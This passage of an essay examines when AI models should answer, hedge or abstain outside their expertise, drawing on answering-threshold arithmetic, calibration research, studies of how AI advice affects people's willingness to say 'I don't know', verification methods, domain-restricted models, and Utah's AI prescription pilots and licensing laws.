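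Choosing the right expert is also difficult. For the tooth extraction, the cardiologist is the better source on strokes and the dentist on bleeding. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve but typically can't judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. A model that quoted this person to support a lockdown would be deferring to an expert in the wrong field.

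The same paper argues that outsiders can't reliably settle disagreements between experts. An outsider might distrust one expert over their financial interests, but wouldn't know whether the other expert's interests were any less compromising. On this view, choosing between them on such grounds is close to trespassing. If that is right, a model that lacks expertise in cardiology should report a dispute among cardiologists without picking a winner. It should also say roughly how opinion divides, because "experts disagree" could describe an even split or a single dissenter.

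Deference can go too far. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that COVID-19 gave people with expertise outside epidemiology unusual responsibilities, so conduct that would be irresponsible in the case of vaccinations might be obligatory in the case of the coronavirus. A model that could only repeat official advice would be unable to help when new evidence made that advice outdated.

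### The rule for answering

A model that has a possible answer must decide whether to give it. Let *q* be the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *k* points and abstaining earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

*q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × *k* = (1 + *k*)*q* − *k*.

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero, which means when

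*q* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains (*k* = 1), the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold is 75% for *k* = 3 and 90% for *k* = 9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) If *k* = 0, as in tests that count only correct answers, guessing never lowers the score. AA-Omniscience sets *k* at 1.

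The rule also suggests how to set the level of reliability that the definition of a trespassing answer leaves unspecified. If a wrong answer in a field typically does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a system that is right 80% of the time isn't reliable enough to give unqualified answers there, even if it does better than many professionals.

### Why the penalty should depend on the stakes

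The penalty *k* represents the harm a wrong answer does relative to the good a right one does. It would be higher for a question about a blood thinner, where a wrong answer could kill someone, than for a question about a film. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but think this is impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose instead stating a threshold in each question's instructions, even a somewhat arbitrary one, so that the rule is explicit for every model.

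A company that offers a model for a particular purpose knows more about the likely harm than a test designer does, but a whole field is only a rough guide to that harm. Law includes both a court's opening hours and the decision whether to plead guilty. If *k* is 3 for the opening hours and 9 for the plea, a model that is 80% likely to be right about each should give the hours and abstain from advising on the plea.

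Higher stakes don't make an answer less likely to be right, just as Ballantyne's mechanic has no less reason to trust her quick test when lives are at risk. A model should consider the penalty for a wrong answer when deciding whether to answer, but how sure it sounds should depend on how likely it is to be right. A model that is 55% likely to be right about a film may answer at *k* = 1, but it shouldn't state the answer as a fact.

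Abstaining isn't always worth zero. If it is worth *a* points, the model should answer when

*q* > (*a* + *k*)/(1 + *k*).

For a medical question with *k* = 9, the threshold for answering depends on what happens if the model abstains. If the user can easily phone a doctor, "I don't know, ask your doctor" might be worth half a point, which raises the threshold from 90% to 95%. If the user is in an emergency with nobody else to ask, abstaining might be worth −2 points, which lowers the threshold to 70%. These numbers are made up, but they show why high stakes don't always mean that a model should abstain more often.

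### Whether models follow the rule

Tests suggest that many models don't adjust well to the penalty for a wrong answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that several leading models almost never abstained, even when extreme penalties meant they should have abstained often.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that frequent abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the threshold it was given. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions, with a threshold stated in the instructions. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference to how often they abstained, which shows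 that they were responding to the offer of abstention and ignoring the threshold.

Moon also tested whether the models would follow the rule if they didn't have to estimate their own chances of being correct. The instructions gave a possible answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly.

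Larger models may do better. Moon reports that four leading models in a case study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) trains models to follow the threshold and offers an explanation for why an earlier attempt failed. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the software has a model answer the same question several times, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 point. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the adjustment leaves them unchanged. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the rewards are 1 and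 −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. The adjustment turns these into 1 and −1 as well, so it erases the difference between the small penalty and the large one.

When He and colleagues removed the division and kept large penalties from dominating the training, a small model learned to respond to the accuracy threshold. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. At the highest setting, its accuracy was still about nine points below the threshold.

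### Whether calibration is humility

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that a perfectly calibrated model can still lack humility. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If it words every answer as "The answer is X", readers don't learn about its doubts, and anyone who trusts the answers will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling compares this to a doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis and tells the patient, "You definitely have X."

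He blames training on human preferences, which rewards a model for sounding sure. He thinks that models are indifferent to truth because their reward doesn't depend on it, and that developers should reward justified confidence instead.

The example shows that a model's internal confidence can be accurate while its words mislead. DeVilling's trivia model is calibrated only in its internal probabilities. If readers take "The answer is X" to mean that the model is at least 95% sure, its stated confidence is too high by at least 25 points. Kalai and colleagues mention calibration of stated confidence, in which the wording matches the chance of being right.

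Even a model with well-calibrated wording might not be humble in Whitcomb and colleagues' sense. It could say that it was 60% sure which blood thinner the father took, then give a detailed schedule for stopping that drug without mentioning the doubt again. Whitcomb and colleagues expect people who own a limitation to draw inferences from a doubtful belief more hesitantly and to look for more information, as the model could have done by asking for the name of the drug.

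DeVilling proposes to measure the problem with a "Confidence-Evidence Ratio":

Φ = (expected confidence of the wording) / (expected support from the evidence).

A value near 1 means that the wording fits the evidence, a much higher value means overconfidence, and a much lower one means underconfidence. DeVilling acknowledges that nobody yet has a good way to measure the support. In the formula, as in a calibration score averaged over many subjects, opposite errors can also cancel out. Suppose one answer has a confidence of 0.9 and support of 0.5, and another has a confidence of 0.5 and support of 0.9. The first is overconfident and the second is underconfident, but the averages are equal, so Φ is 1.

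DeVilling's account of training is plausible, but his paper reports no new experiments, and his examples come from 2024 models. He concludes that until developers reward restraint, models will remain "structurally unable to express what they don't know". Some later models abstain very often on AA-Omniscience, so at least that conclusion is too strong.

### How access to wrong answers affects people

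A model's failure to abstain may also make its users less likely to abstain. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. Some participants also had access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that would mislead the model, so its advice was nearly always wrong.

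In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
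| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In experiment 4, participants saw the advice without asking for it. Across the conditions with no money at stake, participants with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. Only experiment 2 measured confidence. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 76 out of 100 for participants with AI and 30 for those without it.

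The payments match the answering rule with *k* = 1, so participants should have answered only when they were more than 50% likely to be right. In experiment 3, the paid participants without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong. Over six questions, this comes to an average loss of about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Money did make participants ask for advice less often, and those with access to AI gave more correct answers when money was at stake.

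These numbers don't show how much harm chatbots do in ordinary use, because the advice in the experiments was almost always wrong, while newer models the researchers checked often got most of the questions right. The experiments also didn't compare wrong advice from AI with wrong advice from a friend or a web page, so the effect may come from having any suggestion at all. They didn't compare confident advice with hedged advice either, so they can't show whether more careful wording would have helped.

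Two of the researchers had already proposed an explanation in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, written with a colleague. They use the word *Epistemia* for a situation in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence. A search engine returns a list of documents for people to judge, but a language model merges its sources into one fluent answer, which hides their disagreements and lets people skip judging them. The researchers argue that giving the model search tools makes it more convincing but not more knowledgeable.

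The last claim seems too strong, because a system can search for evidence it lacked and show readers where its sources disagree. The rest of the argument fits the experiments but isn't the only explanation for them. Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest that people may trust AI, or that having an answer available makes them see less downside in committing to one.

Style makes the problem worse. Magnus notes that people treat sounding like a physicist as some evidence of knowledge. This is reasonable with human writers, because it is hard to write like a physicist without having spent time on physics. But a chatbot can write like a physicist even where it gets the physics wrong.

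*AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes a study in which people gave too much weight to their own judgment and too little to their advisers'. They also had trouble applying what they knew about an adviser's general quality to a particular decision. They might accept that an adviser usually knew more than they did, but doubt that this was true in the case at hand. So even a user who knows a model's track record may misjudge when to rely on it.

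### Hedges and disclaimers

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which people's reliance on AI depended on how confident it appeared, and in which reliable expressions of uncertainty could improve their accuracy. But expressing uncertainty can also have unintended effects, as *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports from a large experiment on ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. Showing it for individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing it for the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers. Showing it for the relations within an answer made them click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because the display made the answer seem already checked.

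Citations can mislead in a similar way. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust in an answer even when they barely support it.

Hedging words are vague. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models a list that defined "likely" as a 60–70% chance of being right and "highly likely" as 80–90%, but a chatbot's users have no such list. Giving the reason for the doubt may help them more. A user who reads "I'm not sure, because I don't know which drug he takes" knows what to find out.

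The value of a hedge depends on what readers do with it. Suppose a plain right answer scores 1 point, a plain wrong answer loses 9, and abstaining scores 0. Suppose also that a hedge makes readers check before they act, so a hedged wrong answer loses only 1 point, but a hedged right answer scores only 0.7 because checking takes effort. With these made-up numbers, a model should abstain when it is less than about 59% likely to be right, hedge between 59% and 96%, and answer plainly above that. If readers ignore the hedge, a hedged answer scores the same as a plain one, and the model should abstain below 90%.

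A *disclaimer*, such as "I can make mistakes" or "This is not medical advice", usually appears with every answer, or with every answer on a subject. It may remind people to be careful, but it doesn't help them work out which answers to doubt. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. If all 100 carry the same disclaimer, an answer with a disclaimer is still 80% likely to be right. If the model instead puts a specific warning on 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, an answer with a warning is only 40% likely to be right, and an answer without one is 90% likely to be right. Unlike disclaimers, warnings like these require the model to have some idea of when it is wrong.

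Too much hedging is also a problem. Moon's models were right on 35% to 61% of the questions when they had to answer, so by abstaining on 91% they withheld many correct answers. A person who hedged everything would be servile in Whitcomb and colleagues' sense, not humble. In *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility*, Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues (2018) found that people who scored higher on their humility questionnaire tended to be more assertive as well as more open. A model with good evidence that a common drug is safe for most adults should therefore say so plainly.

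Models seem to hedge too little more often than too much. Research reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that they tend to favour decisive answers and use few hedges. They were also less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when an accurate sense of the odds may matter most.

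## Specialist checks and limits on where a model may answer

People who lack expertise in a field can ask someone who has it. At the end of his paper, Ballantyne suggests that perhaps "we should never trespass alone". Asking an expert is like seeking an easement, which in property law is a right to cross someone else's land. Suppose a philosopher who thinks that nobody has free will shows her argument to a neuroscientist, who checks it against what neuroscientists know and tells her it sounds right. She still knows no neuroscience, but her view is more reasonable than before because someone with the evidence and skills she lacks has looked for faults in it.

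This works only if the colleague represents the field, and Ballantyne concedes in a footnote that an outsider may not be able to tell whether they do. Judging whether someone's evidence is representative takes knowledge the outsider lacks. The colleague might also disagree with other qualified experts. Ballantyne leaves both problems open and traces them to Plato. They matter in Pauling's case because his medical partner, Cameron, was as committed to vitamin C as he was, so Cameron's agreement could not replace an independent test.

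An easement also covers only the answer that the expert tested. The neuroscientist's approval of one argument doesn't entitle the philosopher to lecture on the brain. If a pharmacist confirms a model's answer about one drug, that is little evidence that its answer about the next drug is right.

### Checks by sources, tools and other models

Developers can have a model's answer checked in several ways before a user acts on it.

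| Checker | What goes in | What it tests | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative source | The draft answer and a guideline, statute or database | Whether the answer matches the text | The text is outdated or doesn't cover the case, or the model misreads it |
| Specialist model or tool | The part of the question in its field | A calculation or one field's contribution | It gets wrong inputs or a question outside its field |
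| Other general models | The question, often with the draft answer | Whether the models agree | They share the same mistake |
| Human professional | The draft answer and the facts of the case | Whether the answer suits this case | The reviewer lacks time, information or the will to disagree |

Suppose a model drafts the advice that a 78-year-old should stop his blood thinner two days before a tooth extraction. If the software retrieves a dental guideline and has the model compare its draft with it, the conflict should be obvious. But the guideline may cover only simple extractions, and another guideline may differ from it. Choosing between them raises Ballantyne's difficulty again, since the model needs some knowledge of dentistry to tell which one represents the field. Access to sources and tools can also introduce errors. In Han and colleagues' tests, it made about one answer wrong for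 every three it corrected.

Even an almost perfectly reliable calculator can give a dangerous result if its inputs are wrong. If a model enters the weight of a 154-pound (70 kg) patient as 154 kilograms, a tool that sets doses by weight will calculate 2.2 times the correct dose. A specialist language model is a less certain improvement than a calculator. The science models in those tests did worse on average than the general ones, and Mars warns that a system may also send the question to the wrong specialist.

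Checking a model's claims can help even when the same model does the checking. When Zyskind had models recheck their own claims about earlier research as a separate task, the share of correct claims rose from 64% to 93% because the models rejected most of the wrong ones.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) tested a single model playing a panel of doctors with different jobs, such as choosing tests and challenging the leading diagnosis. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenAI's o3 was right about 79% of the time by itself. The panel was right 80% of the time while spending far less on tests, and 85.5% of the time in its most thorough setting. Since o3 played every doctor, the panel made better use of o3's medical knowledge but couldn't add to it.

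Using models from different companies doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

Shared errors make agreement much less informative. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both are right on 64% of the questions and they agree on a wrong answer on about 1.3%. An answer on which they agree is then 98% likely to be right:

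0.64 / (0.64 + 0.013) = 0.98.

Now suppose that both are wrong on 15% of the questions, and that they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when this happens. Both are then right on 75% of the questions and agree on a wrong answer on 9%. An answer on which they agree is only 89% likely to be right:

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.09) = 0.89.

The chance of error is about five times as high, but a user who sees only that two models agree can't tell which situation applies. The risk may be greatest in obscure fields, where different companies' models have probably learned from the same few documents.

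### Review by a professional

A human professional can examine the patient, call the dentist or read a letter that the model hasn't seen. A professional is also less likely than a second model to make the same mistakes as the first. But a professional can approve an answer without really checking it, so a rule that requires human approval needs to define what counts as a review.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law that attempts this on November 24, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines *meaningful review* as a licensed provider's evaluation of a particular output for a particular person before it reaches the patient. The provider must have the authority to change or reject it. Five arrangements wouldn't count:

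- The provider checks only a sample of the outputs.
- The provider checks an output after it has reached the patient.
- The provider confirms only that the system ran or that a form is complete.
- The output goes ahead unless the provider stops it.
- The provider has too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one.

The last of these is probably the hardest to enforce. A doctor who approves 60 prescriptions an hour has a minute for each, which may be enough to check a mild skin cream but not a drug for a patient who takes nine others.

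Even a reviewer with plenty of time may have a reason to go along with the software. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a bleed in the brain. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI system had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did. A radiologist who wrongly overrules a flag may therefore face a harsher jury. But when the researchers also told participants that half of the system's flags were false alarms, only 48.8% sided with the patient, so publishing error rates may make it easier for professionals to disagree with the software.

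The order of review also affects how much people blame the reviewer. In a related study, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand. These studies did not measure accuracy, but a reviewer who forms a view before seeing the model's answer should also provide a more independent check.

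*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested the reverse arrangement, in which a model checks the professional. In 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with a tool that warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinicians made the final decisions. This is good evidence that a clinician with a model can make fewer errors than a clinician alone, but it doesn't show how often clinicians would catch mistakes in a model's own diagnosis.

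### Models confined to one domain

A developer could also build a model that can answer questions in only one field. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, argue for such models in work where errors are dangerous. They take the word "monotropic" from *monotropism*, the theory that autistic attention concentrates on a few interests. Under their definition, developers deliberately restrict a monotropic model's training to one domain, put performance there ahead of breadth, and use training data from validated physical, mathematical or logical models. The resulting model must be predictable inside its domain and plainly incompetent outside it.

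Their case for safety rests on a formula for expected harm:

E[*H*] = Σ *P*(*d*) × *ε*(*d*) × *H*(*d*).

Here *P*(*d*) is the probability that a question belongs to domain *d*, *ε*(*d*) is the model's error rate in that domain, and *H*(*d*) is the harm an error causes there. The sum covers all domains. If a model is almost never wrong in its own domain and refuses every other question, every term is zero or close to zero.

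A hypothetical assistant at an engineering firm gets 80% of its questions about the strength of shafts and 20% about first aid after accidents. An error about first aid does 100 units of harm, while an error about a shaft does 10 because a colleague usually catches it. The table compares a generalist model with one that answers only questions about shafts.

| | Generalist's error rate | Generalist's expected harm | Specialist's error rate | Specialist's expected harm |
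|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafts | 5% | 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.40 | 1% | 0.8 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.08 |
| First aid | 10% | 0.2 × 0.10 × 100 = 2.00 | Refuses | 0 |
| Total | | 2.40 | | 0.08 |

The specialist reduces expected harm by 97%, but most of the reduction comes from refusing questions about first aid. A generalist that refused the same questions would have an expected harm of 0.40 without any specialized training. A model that refused every question would have an expected harm of zero, the best possible score, but it would be useless.

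The formula leaves out the good that right answers do. Suppose a right answer is worth 2 units for a shaft and 15 for first aid, and a refusal is worth nothing. Then the average value of a question is:

- generalist: 0.8 × (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10) + 0.2 × (0.90 × 15 − 0.10 × 100) = 1.12 + 0.70 = 1.82
- specialist: 0.8 × (0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 10) = 1.50

The generalist is now worth more than the specialist, because its first-aid answers do slightly more good than harm. If a wrong first-aid answer did 150 units of harm instead of 100, those answers would do more harm than good, and the specialist would be worth more again. With the original numbers, the best arrangement is to use the specialist for shafts and the generalist for first aid, which is worth 2.20. Leitão Filho and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a generalist sends some questions to specialists and answers the rest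 itself.

Refusing to answer can also do harm. Someone who gets no answer about a chemical burn may consult a worse website or do nothing. The formula also assigns each question to a single domain, which doesn't work for a hybridized question such as whether to close schools. Five single-domain models could each answer their part, but some person or system would still have to combine the answers.

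Leitão Filho and colleagues built Mini-Enedina to show that such a model is feasible. It has 37.5 million adjustable settings, far fewer than a typical chatbot, and uses Timoshenko beam theory to analyse how cylindrical shafts bend and wear out. They trained it on 60,000 problems that other software had generated and solved. On 6,000 new problems from the same source, all its outputs passed automatic checks of their structure and numbers, but at the most advanced level it failed to stop correctly in 15% of its answers.

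Mini-Enedina doesn't refuse questions outside its domain. When asked about history or literature, it produces repetitive, incoherent text. This doesn't meet the working definition of a trespassing answer, because it conveys no confident judgment, but the safety argument assumes an explicit refusal. Questions just outside the domain are more dangerous. The training problems don't cover materials that deform nonlinearly, so a question about a rubber shaft might get a neat calculation that is right only for steel. Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that domains have fuzzy boundaries and that detecting such questions is an unsolved problem.

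The Mini-Enedina paper acknowledges that it didn't compare the model with a generalist given further training on the same 60,000 problems, so the good results may come from the training data rather than the model's lack of other knowledge. No engineer judged the outputs, and the test problems followed the same templates as the training problems. The experiment shows that a small model can learn a narrow task well, but not that lacking other knowledge made it more reliable.

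### The acne pilot in Utah

Institutions can also limit what a system may do, regardless of its abilities. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that on October 5, 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue first-time acne prescriptions, with physicians reviewing its work in three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. The system then prescribes by itself, and physicians review its decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, then check a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the middle stage slightly differently, as covering 500 patients with daily reviews.

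The system serves only adults, prescribes only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and doesn't handle severe acne. It chooses from a list of preapproved treatments using photographs of the face and structured medical information. The list prevents it from inventing a treatment, but the system could still mistake another rash for acne.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, physicians might disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions. The figure doesn't show whether the disagreements were about a choice between two reasonable creams or a dangerous mistake. It could also overstate the system's accuracy if the clinicians saw its recommendation before deciding for themselves.

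Reviewing 100 patients can reveal common mistakes but will probably miss rare ones. If one prescription in 1,000 were seriously wrong, and physicians noticed every such mistake, they would have about a 10% chance of seeing one among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the first 500. Those odds may be acceptable for mild acne, where most errors do little harm, but a drug with a rare but fatal interaction would require reviewing many more patients.

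Under Utah's draft law, neither of the later stages would count as meaningful review, because physicians see the prescriptions only after patients have received them. Systems without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, as Nolla's does. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, expressly grants relief from certain rules and isn't an endorsement. Nolla may not use that relief to offer anything outside its approved proposal or to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs.

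### The dispute over prescription renewals

An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, instead counts reviews by drug class. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class before the system can act alone, and that reviewers then sample about 10%. Counting by class comes closer to testing each of Ballantyne's narrow fields, since 250 good renewals of blood-pressure drugs are weak evidence of how well the system renews epilepsy drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled substances or changing treatment plans.

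In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports the board's argument that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. If the board is right, the pilot has the weakness that Ballantyne finds in retreating to a narrower question. Checking that a patient has a valid prescription due for renewal looks like a matter of records, but whether the patient should keep taking the drug may depend on last week's blood test.

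Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* reports that state officials replied that they consult practising specialists in the relevant field for every health agreement. Both sides could therefore claim that doctors supported them. This is Ballantyne's difficulty in practice, because an official who isn't a doctor can't easily tell whether the board or the consulted specialists better represent medicine. In its letter, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) called each agreement "a controlled test" and pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. According to Tanner, that was still true in November.

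### Licences and competence

A *licence* is legal permission to practise a profession, which is different from *competence*, or expertise in Ballantyne's sense. The two often go together because people must pass examinations to get a licence. But an American medical licence generally covers all of medicine, so a dermatologist may be free to prescribe a heart drug while lacking the evidence to choose one well. Conversely, a retired cardiologist whose licence has lapsed still knows which drug to choose.

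Some laws on AI control only how a system presents itself. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies from falsely implying, through titles or phrases in an AI system or its advertising, that a licensed health professional is providing the advice. The law doesn't depend on the quality of the advice, so a chatbot that described itself as software could give a wrong dose without breaking it. The law still addresses a real problem, since a false title invites unwarranted trust. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects to labels such as "AI doctor" for the same reason and adds that no software holds a medical licence.

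A 2025 Illinois law prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they can't let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment plans that they haven't reviewed and approved. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The ban applies regardless of how well a system performs, which makes it easier to enforce than a test of competence but also blocks systems that might help people who can't find a therapist.

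Developers set limits in their terms of use as well. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. This makes the customer responsible, but ChatGPT may still directly answer a question about a parent's blood thinner. The terms are therefore a poor guide to where the model is competent.

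A company could even get a licence for its AI without any check of the system's competence. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, that would license companies to provide medical care through AI. A company would start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one if its system performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. That test would come after the system had begun treating patients. If the state took more than 90 days to decide on the provisional licence, the company would receive it automatically on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

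*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes tying permission more closely to evidence. It distinguishes five levels of autonomy, from supplying information to managing care adaptively, and assigns a level to each task in its setting rather than to a whole system. The same model might therefore renew an acne cream by itself but only suggest changes to a heart drug. At the middle level, a person approves each action before the system carries it out, as in the first stage of the acne pilot. A hospital would need evidence from that deployment before allowing more autonomy, and it would withdraw the permission if the conditions that justified it no longer held. Liu and Liu haven't tested whether hospitals could apply the scheme consistently, and the scheme doesn't settle how accurate a system must be. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI,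 asked in Tanner's report whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, and said that nobody knows.
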